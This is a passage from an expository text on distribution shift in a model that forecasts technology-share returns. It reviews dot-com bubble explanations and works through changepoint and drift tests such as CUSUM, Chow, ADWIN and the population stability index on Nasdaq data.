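Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, measured which type of shift lowers a model's accuracy more on tabular data. Their benchmark, WhyShift, includes US census records, which a model might use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained models on one population, often a US state, tested them on another, and attributed the loss of accuracy to changes in P(x) or P(y given x).

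Accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points in 169 pairs of populations. The paper's introduction attributes 80% of these drops mainly to a change in P(y given x), while its detailed results give 87.2%. A 2025 revision covers 45 training methods in 90,000 configurations, using 172 pairs from eight datasets. Changes in P(y given x) were again the most common. Methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

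A missing input can produce concept shift. A model trained on Californians predicted incomes badly in Puerto Rico because it had no information about language, which affects income differently in the two places. Adding language as an input reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding valuation might have helped the stock model in the same way, although the Californian data had the advantage of already including people who spoke different languages.

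These results are weaker evidence about changes over time. Most of the pairs compare places, and the study counted only pairs in which accuracy had fallen sharply. In its one comparison between years, 2010 against 2017, changes in P(y given x) accounted for just 13% of the loss. A later and larger study, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), tested 7,650 pairs from three census datasets. It also treats missing variables as a source of concept shift, but all its pairs compare places. Neither study can show how often concept shift would affect a model of share returns.

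### Which companies count as technology

People assign the flag T, and its meaning can change. In the late 1990s, some companies adopted an Internet name without changing their business. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied the share prices of companies that announced such names. Over the ten days around the announcement, the average abnormal return (the return beyond what normal market movements would explain) was about 74%. The gain was similar whether or not a company had much to do with the Internet, and they found no later decline that reversed it. Rau writes on his website that investors in hot markets buy companies with even a vague connection to the fashionable industry.

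The effect on the model depends on how the data supplier assigns the technology flag. The Tuck School sorts companies by industry code, so a new name alone would not move a company into technology. A database that applies today's labels to past years is riskier. Suppose it contains 500 technology shares, and ten of them joined the group that year because the companies changed their names. If the database counts those ten as technology from January, their 74% gains add about 1.5 points to the technology premium, although nobody could have identified them in January.

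Studies also define technology shares differently at the same date. Ofek and Richardson, in *DotCom Mania*, used Morgan Stanley's list of 400 pure Internet companies, which left out Cisco and Microsoft. Brunnermeier and Nagel's technology group included Cisco because its price was high relative to its sales. Both studies cover the boom, but their technology premiums would differ.

The official sectors have also changed. In September 2018, S&P Dow Jones Indices and MSCI, which jointly maintain the sector classification, moved Alphabet and Facebook (now Meta) from information technology to communication services, and eBay to consumer discretionary. Technology returns after the move exclude these companies, which affects part of the period from 2013 to 2024, when the sector usually beat the index. The companies' businesses had not changed, but T = 1 now referred to a different group, with a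 different distribution of returns. This is by definition concept shift, and a modeler can remove it by applying one set of labels to the whole record.

### The bubble explanation

In a price bubble, investors pay more for shares than the companies' future profits can justify, often because they expect prices to keep rising. Traders who recognize a bubble can sell short by borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. If enough traders do this, the price should fall.

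Ofek and Richardson argue that Internet shares were too hard to borrow. The Internet sector returned more than 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000, then lost the entire gain by the end of 2000. In February 2000, short sellers had sold 2.8% of the average Internet company's shares, compared with 1.8% for other companies. Lenders of Internet shares paid short sellers 4.3% interest on their cash deposits, compared with 5.4% for other shares, and a low rate usually means a share is hard to borrow. After trading costs, 36% of the pairs of Internet options implied a share price below the actual one, compared with 23.8% of other pairs. Traders would normally remove such a difference by selling the shares short.

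"DotCom Mania: The Rise and Fall of Internet Stock Prices" links the crash to a sudden increase in the number of shares for sale. After a company first sells shares to the public, a lockup agreement temporarily prevents its insiders from selling theirs. By the summer of 2000, lockups on almost $300 billion of Internet shares had expired. In the six months after a lockup ended, prices fell by as much as 33% relative to an index of Internet shares.

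This evidence explains how individual shares performed better than it explains when the crash came. Before March 2000, Internet shares beat the Internet index by 0.23% a day while lockups were in force and by 0.01% a day afterwards. From March to December 2000, they did slightly better after their lockups expired. The overlap between the wave of expiries and the market's peak is striking, but it is a single event.

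Difficulty in selling short also cannot explain why professional investors bought. Brunnermeier and Nagel examined the quarterly holdings filings of 53 managers of hedge funds, which are lightly regulated and free to bet on falling prices. In March 2000 these managers had 31% of their share portfolios in expensive Nasdaq technology shares, which made up 21% of the market. That proportion had jumped from 16% to 29% in a single quarter of 1999. The filings leave out short positions, but the funds' returns indicate that these did not offset the bet on technology.

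The managers also seem to have timed their sales well. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat shares with similar characteristics by about 4.5% a quarter, because they tended to cut their holdings in a company before its share price collapsed. The study concludes that hedge funds knew about the bubble and profited from its growth. The funds in the sample held only about 0.3% of all US shares, so the study describes what skilled investors did but doesn't establish that they moved prices.

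Ofek and Richardson attribute much of the optimism to individual investors. They found that institutions held a median of 25.9% of the shares in Internet companies, compared with 40.2% in other companies. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011), however, reports that institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did from 1997 to March 2000, then sold widely while individuals bought faster. Both findings can be true, because institutions can be large buyers of technology shares in general while owning relatively little of the pure Internet companies.

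If the bubble explanation is correct, the premium in the training window partly reflected rising optimism and had to end. A forecaster who knew this would still not have known when. Stanley Druckenmiller, the chief investment officer of Soros Fund Management, later said that his firm had bet on the crash too early, in 1999. Tiger Management, the large hedge fund firm with the least exposure to technology, did not survive until the crash. Tests for explosive price growth are designed to identify bubbles from prices alone.

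### High prices and uncertain growth

Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, argue that the prices of March 2000 could have been reasonable. They begin with a standard formula for the value of a share whose dividends grow at a constant rate:

P / D = 1 / (r − g)

P is the share price, D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return investors require, and g is the yearly growth rate of dividends. If r is 20% and P is 50 times D, g must be 18%.

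If investors do not know g, the fair price is the average of 1 / (r − g) over the possible values of g. This average is higher than 1 / (r − g) at the average g, because faster growth raises the price more than equally slower growth lowers it. In the paper's example, g is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and an average growth rate of 13.06% is enough to justify the same price. If investors had been certain of 13.06%, the price would have been only 14 times the dividend.

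The example depends heavily on the most optimistic outcomes. The range for g ends at 19.99%, just below the required return of 20%, at which the formula gives an infinite price. The top tenth of the range accounts for about two-thirds of the ratio of 50. Pastor and Veronesi use a fuller model for Nasdaq companies, many of which paid no dividends. They value companies relative to their book value, roughly assets minus debts, and assume that competition eventually removes unusually high profits. They calculate how uncertain investors must have been to pay the prices of 10 March 2000 and judge that level of uncertainty high but plausible, partly because the model also produces share-price swings similar to the real ones.

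Other evidence supports the idea that uncertainty was high. Profitability varied more between Nasdaq companies in the late 1990s, companies sold shares to the public at an unusually early stage, and prices reacted more strongly to earnings announcements. This evidence matters a great deal because Pastor and Veronesi infer the uncertainty from the same prices they use it to explain. A 74% gain from a name change is still hard to attribute to a careful estimate of growth, but Pastor and Veronesi accept that some investors behaved irrationally. They claim only that irrationality is not needed to explain the overall level of prices. They also object that Ofek and Richardson never show that limits on short selling could raise prices that much.

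On this account, the boom came partly from encouraging news and greater uncertainty, and the crash came from disappointing news about growth. Investors need not have expected high returns during the boom or low returns during the crash. The average return that a model learned from 1992–2000 data would then mostly reflect surprises, which a forecaster has no reason to project forward.

### The small-sample explanation

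Technology shares may not have had a stable premium before the crash. The standard error of the 1992–2000 estimate is larger than the estimated premium. The Nasdaq's average yearly return relative to the S&P 500 was 27 percentage points lower from 2000 to 2002 than from 1992 to 1999, but this difference is also uncertain. If the yearly gaps are independent and equally variable, its standard error is 14.3 points and its t-value is 1.9, below the 2.3 or so that statisticians would usually require with eleven years of data. The evidence for a change is weaker still, because the test divides the years at a date chosen after seeing the crash.

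Choosing the technology sector after seeing its success raises the same problem as trying many models and keeping the best. If ten sectors had no true premiums and their results were independent, the best of them would still have a t-value of about 1.5 on average, roughly the same as technology's for 1992–1999. In *Be Wary of Black-Box Trading Algorithms*, Smith (2019) fitted 9,900 models to predict the next day's S&P 500 level in 2016, each using two of 100 possible inputs. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual index. Smith asks readers to suppose that its inputs were the temperatures in Curtin, Australia, and Antelope, Montana, which an algorithm would have no basis for rejecting.

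A technology premium is more plausible than an effect of Australian weather on US shares, since people had economic reasons to expect growth from the Internet. The small-sample explanation also applies only to the average. The variance of technology's return relative to the index was nearly six times as high from 1997 to 2000 as from 2016 to 2020, a ratio that chance would rarely produce in samples of four or five years of monthly returns. So the data was not stationary, even if the true average premium never changed. A model that predicts only averages would not capture this change, but an investor would need to know about it when deciding how much money to risk.

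The premium could also have kept changing, rather than staying constant or breaking suddenly once. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* uses a model, developed by Jeong and Rothenhäusler, in which many small, unpredictable changes affect inputs and outcomes together, and the changes in neighboring periods are similar. In such a model, the premium differs a little from year to year, and the crash is a large movement in that continuing process.

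The returns don't show which explanation is right. The evidence for a bubble is strongest for Internet companies in 1998–2000, when prices, name changes and trading restrictions all suggest that shares were overpriced. The evidence is much weaker for the technology sector from 1992 to 1997, when the average gap was small and the small-sample explanation is enough to account for it.

### When forecasts affect the market

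People who act on a forecast of share prices can change the prices. Suppose investors expect a technology premium of f points, and their buying adds λ × f to next year's premium. The companies' results alone would produce a premium of μ, so

actual premium = μ + λ × f

If investors expect each year what they received the year before, and λ is below 1, the premium settles at μ / (1 − λ). With μ at 2 points and λ at 0.7, this is 6.7 points. Each year's return then matches the forecast, but most of that return comes from investors acting on the forecast. When they run out of new money, λ falls to zero and the premium drops to 2 points. If they sell, the premium can become negative.

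A single investor using the 1992–2000 model would not have moved prices noticeably, but many people had drawn the same conclusion from the same returns. Greenwood and Nagel (2009), in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, compared US mutual fund managers of different ages. Around the peak, younger managers held more technology shares than older ones with the same investment style. Unlike the older managers, they also bought more after technology had done well. Savers put large sums into the younger managers' funds before the peak, which increased the effect of these managers' purchases. Age is an imperfect measure of experience, but the result fits the idea that people who remembered only the boom misjudged technology shares in the same way as the model.

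Publicizing a pattern can also weaken it. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 characteristics that academic studies had used to predict differences in share returns. Portfolios based on them earned 26% less after the original study's data ended, and 58% less after publication. The 26% drop is an upper limit on how much of the original return came from chance findings. The paper attributes the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. If the fitted technology premium of 7.3 points had shrunk by 58%, about 3 points would have remained.

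Feedback can also damage models that don't involve share prices. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines US subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit records, issued from 1997 to 2006. Lenders increasingly sold these loans to investors, who used statistical models to predict default from recorded facts such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A loan officer might also know that the borrower's job was insecure, but investors did not receive that information, so it did not affect the price they paid. Lenders therefore had less reason to collect it or act on it.

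Suppose that 5% of approved borrowers with a certain credit score have insecure jobs. If 40% of those borrowers default and 5% of the others do, the overall default rate is 6.8%. If lenders stop checking jobs and the proportion with insecure ones rises to 25%, the default rate roughly doubles to 13.8%. This is concept shift, because the probability of default for the same score has changed, and lenders caused it by responding to the model.

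The interest rates on real loans show this change in lenders' behavior. In the late 1990s, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained less than a tenth of the variation in rates. By 2006 they explained nearly half, because lenders were basing rates mainly on information investors could see. A default model fitted to the early loans then predicted too few defaults on the later ones. Falling house prices also raised defaults, but the model's errors were systematic. It underestimated defaults among the borrowers for whom the unrecorded information mattered most.

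## Detecting a change from prediction errors

A modeler can measure a forecast's error once the outcome is known. A run of large or one-sided errors may mean that the regime has changed, but such runs also occur by chance. Any rule for raising an alarm therefore trades detection delay (the time between a change and the alarm) against false alarms (alarms raised when nothing has changed).

When a standard test with settings fixed in advance is applied to quarterly returns starting in 1999, it raises an alarm at the end of 2000, nine months after technology shares peaked. If a modeler had based the settings on the whole 1992–2000 window and begun monitoring in 2001, the test would never have raised an alarm.

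### Waiting for outcomes

The model in the example forecasts returns a year ahead. A modeler who waits for full-year errors therefore can't evaluate its forecast for 2001, made at the start of January, until the end of December.

Forecasting quarters or months shortens the wait for each prediction error, but doesn't make the average premium easier to estimate. Issuing a new one-year forecast every month doesn't help much, because forecasts made a month apart share 11 of their 12 months. If monthly returns are independent, the errors of two such forecasts have a correlation of about 0.92, so a test that treats them as separate evidence will raise far too many false alarms.

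Forecasters can sometimes revise a forecast before the outcome is known. In October 2001, analysts expected the earnings of technology companies to grow by 59.8% in 2002, according to the Boston Fed's *Stock Market Report* (2003). They cut the figure to 41.3% by April, 30.4% by July and 5.6% by October, and it stood at 2.4% at the end of the year. These revisions were all downward, which is a sign of a faulty forecast, since a good one should be as likely to rise as to fall at its next revision.

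### How fast a modeler can establish a change

Suppose the technology premium used to average μ points a month and a modeler wants to know whether it has dropped by δ. The average of n new months has a standard error of σ / √n, where σ is the standard deviation of the monthly gap between technology shares and the market. A one-sided test at the 5% level reports a drop when the new average is more than 1.645 standard errors below μ. To report a real drop 80% of the time, the test needs δ to exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard errors:

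δ = (1.645 + 0.84) × σ / √n

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 6.2 × σ² / δ²

With σ at 6 points a month, a drop of 3 points takes about 25 months to establish, and a drop of 1 point takes more than 18 years. Halving the drop quadruples the time needed.

A measured value of σ can replace the assumed one. It can be calculated by subtracting the monthly returns in TickerLeague's *S&P 500 (SPX) Historical Monthly & Quarterly Returns* from those in its *NASDAQ Composite (^IXIC) Historical Monthly & Quarterly Returns* and taking the standard deviation of the differences. The result depends heavily on the period.

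| Period used to measure σ | σ, points a month | Drop of 3 points | Drop of 2 points | Drop of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 3.72 | 10 months | 22 months | 7.1 years |
| 1992–2000 | 5.14 | 19 months | 41 months | 13.6 years |
| Assumed value | 6.00 | 25 months | 56 months | 18.5 years |
| 2000–2002 | 8.06 | 45 months | 101 months | 33.4 years |

The Nasdaq beat the S&P 500 by an average of 0.8 points a month from 1992 to 1999 and trailed it by 1.1 points a month from 2000 to 2002, a drop of about 2 points. At the volatility of 2000–2002, a modeler would need almost nine years of data to establish a drop of that size, while the whole crash lasted 31 months.

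The formula is optimistic because it treats the old average as known. If the modeler estimated it from m months, the standard error of the difference becomes σ√(1/n + 1/m), and the requirement is

1/n = δ² / (6.2σ²) − 1/m

With 108 months of data from 1992 to 2000 and σ at 6, detecting a drop of 3 points takes 32 months instead of 25. For a drop of 1 point, the right side is negative, so no amount of later data is enough. Even with unlimited data after the change, the test would detect the drop only about half the time, because nine years of old data leave the estimate of the earlier average return too uncertain.

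### The Chow test for a known break date

A modeler who has a candidate date for the break, chosen for reasons other than the returns themselves, can use the Chow test, which dates from 1960. It has four steps:

1. Fit the model to the whole record and add up the squared errors. Call the total SSR.
2. Split the record at the candidate date, fit the model separately to each part and add up the squared errors again. Call these totals SSR₁ and SSR₂.
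3. Calculate how much the split reduced the errors, relative to the errors that remain:

   F = [(SSR − SSR₁ − SSR₂) / p] / [(SSR₁ + SSR₂) / (n − 2p)]

   where n is the number of observations and p is the number of values fitted in each part.
4. Compare F with the value that it would exceed only 5% of the time if nothing had changed.

Splitting the sample always reduces the squared errors, even when the data are pure noise, so the test depends on the size of the reduction. For a model that fits only an average premium, p is 1 and F is the square of the ordinary t-value for the difference between the two averages.

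Splitting the yearly gaps for 1992–2002 at the start of 2000, as in the earlier comparison that gave a t-value of 1.9, reduces the sum of squared errors from 5,583 to 3,997. F is therefore (5,583 − 3,997) / (3,997 / 9), or 3.6, which is below the 5% threshold of 5.1 for this many years. Monthly returns also give an F of 3.6, below their threshold of 3.9. The test does not detect a break at the 5% level in either series, although the data include the entire crash.

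The Chow test also assumes that returns are equally volatile before and after the break, but their volatility changed. A version of the monthly test that allows for different volatilities gives a t-value of 1.4, equivalent to an F of about 2.

### The Andrews and Bai–Perron tests for unknown dates

A modeler who looks at a chart would probably place the break at the market's peak rather than at the start of 2000, which was chosen for convenience. Moving the break to the end of February 2000 raises F on the monthly data to 8.05. If the modeler had chosen that date in advance, an F this large would occur by chance about once in 200 times.

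Nobody chose the break date in advance. The Nasdaq beat the S&P 500 by 21 percentage points in February 2000, and placing the break immediately after that month puts the best month in the first part and most of the crash in the second. A search through pure noise will usually find a split that looks impressive, as happens when someone tries many models and keeps the best.

The Andrews test (1993) accounts for the search for a break date. A modeler calculates F for every possible date except those in the first and last 15% of the record, which would leave too little data on one side of the break to fit the model. The test statistic is the largest of these values, often written sup F. Its threshold comes from the distribution of the largest F in records with no break, so it is higher than the threshold for a single date.

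For 1992–2002, this means 93 candidate dates, and the largest F is the 8.05 at the end of February 2000. That is above the 10% threshold of about 7.1 but just below the usual 5% threshold of about 8.7, so evidence that looked overwhelming for a fixed date falls short once the test allows for the search. Also allowing for the change in volatility reduces the statistic at that date to 4.9.

The Bai–Perron method (1998) extends the search to several breaks. The modeler first chooses the maximum number of breaks and the shortest permitted segment. For each number of breaks, a computer finds the set of dates that minimizes the total squared error. With 132 months, there are 8,515 ways to place two breaks, before any limit on segment length. The computer calculates the squared error of every possible segment once and combines the results, so it doesn't have to fit each combination separately. The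 modeler tests one break against none, then two against one, and stops when another break no longer reduces the errors by enough. Each test has its own threshold, which again accounts for the search over dates.

If each segment must last at least 20 months, the best pair of breaks in the monthly data falls at the end of May 1998 and the end of February 2000. The Nasdaq led by an average of 0.2 points a month before the first break and 4.0 points a month between the two, then trailed by 1.9 points a month after the second. Adding the second break gives a statistic of about 9.0, below the 5% threshold of about 10.1, so the evidence for this division is again suggestive but not conclusive. Two breaks do fit the record better than one, because they separate the last 21 months of the boom from the six quieter years before it.

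All of these tests are retrospective and use a completed record. A modeler who ran them in the summer of 2000 would have had only a few months of returns from after the peak, and the 15% rule would have excluded those months as possible starting points for a new regime.

### Repeated testing and false alarms

Someone monitoring a model has another problem, because each new month brings another opportunity to test. If 20 tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

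1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

When a modeler repeats a test as the record grows, each test reuses earlier data, so the chance of a false alarm rises more slowly than it would with independent tests. For a two-sided 5% test on normally distributed data, the chance reaches about 14% after five evenly spaced tests and 25% after 20. It approaches 100% if the modeler keeps testing indefinitely.

One correction is to divide the permitted error rate among the tests, so that 20 tests sharing a 5% rate each run at the 0.25% level. This works when the number of tests is fixed, but a monitor with no end date needs a different target, usually the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. Monitoring several series shortens this time. If ten independent series each have a false alarm once in 80 years on average, the group will have one about every eight years.

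### The cumulative sum test

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, began as a method of quality control in factories. It adds up shortfalls from the expected value and raises an alarm when the total becomes too large:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + expected − observed − k)

The sum S starts at zero. Subtracting the allowance k in every period keeps ordinary noise from building up, and taking the maximum with zero keeps good results from offsetting later bad ones. The method signals a change when S reaches the threshold h. This version detects only drops in the premium; detecting increases requires a second sum with the signs reversed.

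A common choice for k is half of the drop that the modeler wants to detect. The choice of h sets the balance between delay and false alarms. If k and h are in standard deviations and b = h + 1.166, a good approximation for independent, bell-shaped data is

average time to a false alarm ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²)

For quarterly data with k at 0.5, this gives the following times. The last column shows the average delay when the premium drops by one standard deviation, calculated with a matching formula.

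| Threshold h, standard deviations | Average time to a false alarm | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years | 4.4 quarters |
| 3 | 30 years | 6.4 quarters |
| 4 | 85 years | 8.3 quarters |
| 5 | 235 years | 10.3 quarters |

Raising h from 2 to 5 makes false alarms 24 times rarer and roughly doubles the delay, which is worthwhile for a large drop. Smaller drops take much longer to push S over the threshold.

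### Running the test by hand from 1999 to 2003

The settings come only from the 28 quarters from 1992 to 1998, before the run begins. In those quarters, the gap (the Nasdaq's return minus the S&P 500's) averaged 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 5.14 points. The expected value is therefore 1.1, k is half a standard deviation, or 2.6, and h is four standard deviations, or 20.6. Each quarter, S changes by 1.1 − 2.6 − gap, or −1.5 − gap, but cannot fall below zero. On the 1992–1998 data, S never rises above 8.

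The Nasdaq returns below use month-end levels from Inflation Tool and, for the first three quarters of 2003, StatMuse. The S&P 500 returns are compounded from monthly figures from StatMuse and TickerLeague, whose rounding can shift a quarterly return by about 0.1 percentage points. All returns exclude dividends.

| Quarter | Nasdaq | S&P 500 | Gap, points | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 Q1 | +12.3% | +4.6% | +7.6 | 0 |
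| 1999 Q2 | +9.1% | +6.7% | +2.4 | 0 |
| 1999 Q3 | +2.2% | −6.6% | +8.8 | 0 |
| 1999 Q4 | +48.2% | +14.5% | +33.6 | 0 |
| 2000 Q1 | +12.4% | +2.0% | +10.4 | 0 |
| 2000 Q2 | −13.3% | −2.9% | −10.3 | 8.8 |
| 2000 Q3 | −7.4% | −1.2% | −6.2 | 13.5 |
| 2000 Q4 | −32.7% | −8.1% | −24.6 | **36.6 (alarm)** |
| 2001 Q1 | −25.5% | −12.1% | −13.4 | 48.5 |
| 2001 Q2 | +17.4% | +5.5% | +11.9 | 35.1 |
| 2001 Q3 | −30.6% | −15.0% | −15.6 | 49.2 |
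| 2001 Q4 | +30.1% | +10.3% | +19.8 | 27.9 |
| 2002 Q1 | −5.4% | −0.1% | −5.3 | 31.7 |
| 2002 Q2 | −20.7% | −13.7% | −7.0 | 37.2 |
| 2002 Q3 | −19.9% | −17.6% | −2.3 | 38.0 |
| 2002 Q4 | +13.9% | +7.9% | +6.0 | 30.5 |
| 2003 Q1 | +0.4% | −3.6% | +4.0 | 25.0 |
| 2003 Q2 | +21.0% | +14.9% | +6.1 | 17.4 |
| 2003 Q3 | +10.1% | +2.2% | +7.9 | 8.0 |
| 2003 Q4 | +12.1% | +11.6% | +0.5 | 6.0 |

The alarm sounds at the end of December 2000. By then the Nasdaq had lost about two-thirds of the index points it would lose between its peak and its low, but anyone still holding it would lose another 55% by October 2002. An even larger share of its loss relative to the market came before the alarm. The quarterly gaps from April 2000 to September 2002 add up to −53 percentage points, and 41 of those points came before the alarm.

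Replacing the Nasdaq with the Technology Select Sector SPDR, a fund that holds the technology shares of the S&P 500, gives the same alarm date. With the fund's month-end values from Inflation Tool and the same settings, S is about 18 at the end of September 2000 and 41 at the end of December. The fund's worst fall was 82.05%, from 27 March 2000 to 9 October 2002, according to Total Real Returns. It lost 62% from the alarm to the end of September 2002.

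A more sensitive threshold would have gained little time. Setting h at two standard deviations instead of four would have triggered the alarm three months earlier, at the end of September 2000, but would also have produced a false alarm every ten years on average. Setting h at three or five standard deviations gives the same date as four.

A monitor usually restarts S at zero after an alarm. If the modeler had done this and kept the other settings, S would have reached 14.1 in the third quarter of 2001 and never come close to 20.6 again. Almost all the evidence for a lower premium came from three quarters of 2000.

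### What the alarm was responding to

The average of 85 years between false alarms assumes that volatility stayed at its 1992–1998 level. In 2000–2002, the quarterly gap's standard deviation was 12.9 points, two and a half times that level. At this higher volatility, with an unchanged average premium, the same k and h would produce a false alarm about every 11 quarters. The alarm of December 2000 is therefore good evidence that the distribution of returns had changed, but much weaker evidence that the average premium had fallen.

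A modeler can adjust k and h for higher volatility, but this can keep the monitor from raising an alarm. Suppose someone fits the model to 1992–2000, as in the example, and begins monitoring in January 2001. The quarterly gaps in those nine years average 1.4 points with a standard deviation of 9.0, so k is 4.5 and h is 36. S peaks at about 13 in the third quarter of 2001, and the monitor raises no alarm in 2001 or 2002. The crash months in the training window lower the expected premium and widen the range of results that count as normal.

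The calibration period matters more here than the threshold. Calibrating on 1992–1999 raises h to 30.5, but the alarm still occurs in December 2000.

Market analysts had simpler monitors, and these did not perform well either. A common one compares an index with its average over the previous 200 days. According to a Boston Fed review, the Nasdaq was below that average on every day of 2002 after January except two in March. The signal was correct but added little in the third year of a fall. The review also found that a momentum indicator based on rising and falling shares had failed to predict the Nasdaq's two major declines that year.

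### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent observations and shortens it when the older and newer parts differ. After each new observation, the algorithm considers ways to cut the window in two. For a cut that leaves n₀ old and n₁ new observations, it compares the difference between the two averages with a limit:

limit = √[ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/d) / 2 ]

Here n is the length of the whole window, d is the permitted chance of a false alarm, and the data must lie between 0 and 1. Dividing d by n corrects for trying many cuts. If the difference exceeds the limit, the algorithm drops the oldest observations and repeats the comparison. In practice, the algorithm stores summaries of blocks instead of every observation and tests only the cuts between blocks.

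The limit holds for any bounded data, so the modeler does not need to assume bell-shaped errors or choose the size of the drop in advance. This generality makes ADWIN slow to detect changes in small samples. Suppose the modeler applies it to the monthly gaps of 1992–2002, rescaling them from a range of −25 to +25 points and setting d at 5%. For the cut at the end of February 2000, with 98 months before it and 34 after, the limit is 21 points a month, but the actual difference was 2.9 points. A refined formula that uses the measured variance lowers the limit to about 16 points. No other cut comes closer to its limit, so at the end of 2002 ADWIN would still have kept every month since January 1992.

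ADWIN works much better when outcomes are frequent. Suppose a classifier has made 10,000 predictions with an error rate of 20%, and the rate rises to 30%. By the same formula, ADWIN would detect the change after about 730 more predictions. A company that scores thousands of transactions a day could reach that number within hours if it quickly learns which predictions were wrong.

### Bayesian online changepoint detection

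The tests described so far end in a yes-or-no decision. Bayesian online changepoint detection instead assigns a probability to every possible time since the last change, called the run length. A modeler must specify how often changes occur, how noisy the observations are and what averages are plausible in a new regime. With each observation, the calculation proceeds as follows:

1. For each run length, calculate how likely the new observation is, given only the observations since that possible change.
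2. Multiply by the previous probability of the run length and by 1 − H, where H is the chance of a change in any one period. This is the weight for the regime continuing.
3. Calculate how likely the observation would be in a new regime and multiply by H. This is the weight for a change.
4. Divide all the weights by their total so that they add up to 1.

Suppose H is 1/40, or one change every ten years on average in quarterly data. The old premium is 1.1 points a quarter, the noise has a standard deviation of 5.14 points, and a new regime's premium is drawn from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. In the last quarter of 1999, the gap was 33.6 points, more than six standard deviations above the old premium, so the weight for a change is tens of thousands of times the weight for no change.

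The method would thus have reported a change three months before the peak, but the change would have been a rise in the expected premium, to about 27 points a quarter, rather than a warning of a crash. It would have corrected this by the end of June 2000, six months before the alarm in the cumulative sum test. After a gap of −10.3 points, the probability that another regime had begun that quarter would have been about 74%, and the expected premium would have fallen to about −6 points.

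But under the same assumptions, the rebounds of 11.9 and 19.8 points in the second and fourth quarters of 2001 also count as probable changes. Because the noise is fixed at the level of the calm years, the calculation divides a volatile period into short regimes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 12.9 points instead, the probability of a change in the last quarter of 1999 drops to about 5%. Modelers can also estimate the noise level, which makes the method less sensitive to single extreme quarters. They must still choose H by judgment, because one or two possible breaks provide little evidence of how often breaks occur.

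### A recent comparison on real returns

Researchers can also compare methods by the accuracy of the resulting forecasts, which doesn't require knowing the true date of a change. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, compared several methods on the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from January 1990 to November 2016. Their own procedure compares candidate models in pairs rather than looking for break dates. It uses a separately chosen stretch of recent data for each comparison and keeps the winner. The alternatives included models with fixed training windows, ordinary cross-validation and a regime-switching model, which estimates the current market state from several possible ones.

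The score was an out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared returns)

A forecast of zero scores 0, a perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast less accurate than a forecast of zero scores below 0. Over the whole period the adaptive procedure scored 0.049, 14% better than the best fixed window. A portfolio based on its forecasts had a monthly Sharpe ratio (the average return above cash divided by volatility) of 0.33, against 0.30 for the best fixed window.

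The differences were larger in recessions, when Capponi and colleagues expected old data to be least reliable:

| Recession | Adaptive procedure, R² | Alternatives, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.027 | Shortest window 0.009; regime-switching, medium and long windows negative |
| 2001 | 0.125 | Best long window 0.117; cross-validation 0.071 |
| 2008 | 0.041 | Best long window 0.039 |

The regime-switching model is the closest of these methods to a change detector, and in 1990 it did worse than a forecast of zero. Three recessions are too few to rank the methods with confidence. In the 2001 recession, which followed the dot-com peak, the adaptive procedure's advantage over the best long window was only 0.008, so a forecaster who kept a long history and never detected a change would have done nearly as well.

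## Detecting a change before the outcomes are known

A forecaster knows a model's inputs on the day of the forecast but may wait a year for the outcome. A test that compares new inputs with the training inputs can therefore signal a change earlier than a test on prediction errors.

In the example, a test of the model's inputs cannot detect the change if the only input is the technology flag, because the flag is the same whether technology shares rise or fall. Valuations left their earlier range before the crash, and a test for explosive price growth dates the start of the boom to mid-1995, but neither could show when prices would fall.

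### Comparing one input at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of a numerical input, such as companies' price-to-sales ratios in the training window and today. For every value z, the modeler calculates the proportion of each sample at or below z, written F_old(z) and F_new(z). The test statistic is the largest difference between the two:

D = largest value of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

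If 60% of companies had a ratio of 4 or less in the training window and 35% do today, D is at least 0.25. With n old and m new observations, chance alone produces a D above

1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

about 5% of the time. For 500 companies in each sample this threshold is 0.086, so a D of 0.25 raises an alarm. For a yes-or-no input such as the technology flag, the modeler compares proportions instead. If about a fifth of the 500 companies are technology companies, that proportion must change by about five percentage points to trigger an alarm.

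A model with 20 inputs needs 20 tests. Dividing the 5% error rate among them raises the threshold for D from 0.086 to 0.116.

The formula assumes independent observations, but a rise in the whole market lifts nearly every company's valuation in the same month. If 500 shares carry only as much information as five, as in the earlier calculation for returns, the threshold should be roughly ten times as high, and without that correction the test would raise many false alarms.

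### The population stability index

Lenders often monitor their credit models with the population stability index (PSI). The modeler divides the range of an input into buckets and compares the proportions of old and new observations in each one:

PSI = sum over buckets of (new − old) × ln(new / old)

No term is ever negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose the buckets each held a quarter of the companies in the training window, and valuations have since risen:

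| Price-to-sales ratio | Old proportion | New proportion | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| 1 to 2 | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| 2 to 4 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Above 4 | 25% | 50% | 0.173 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.36 |

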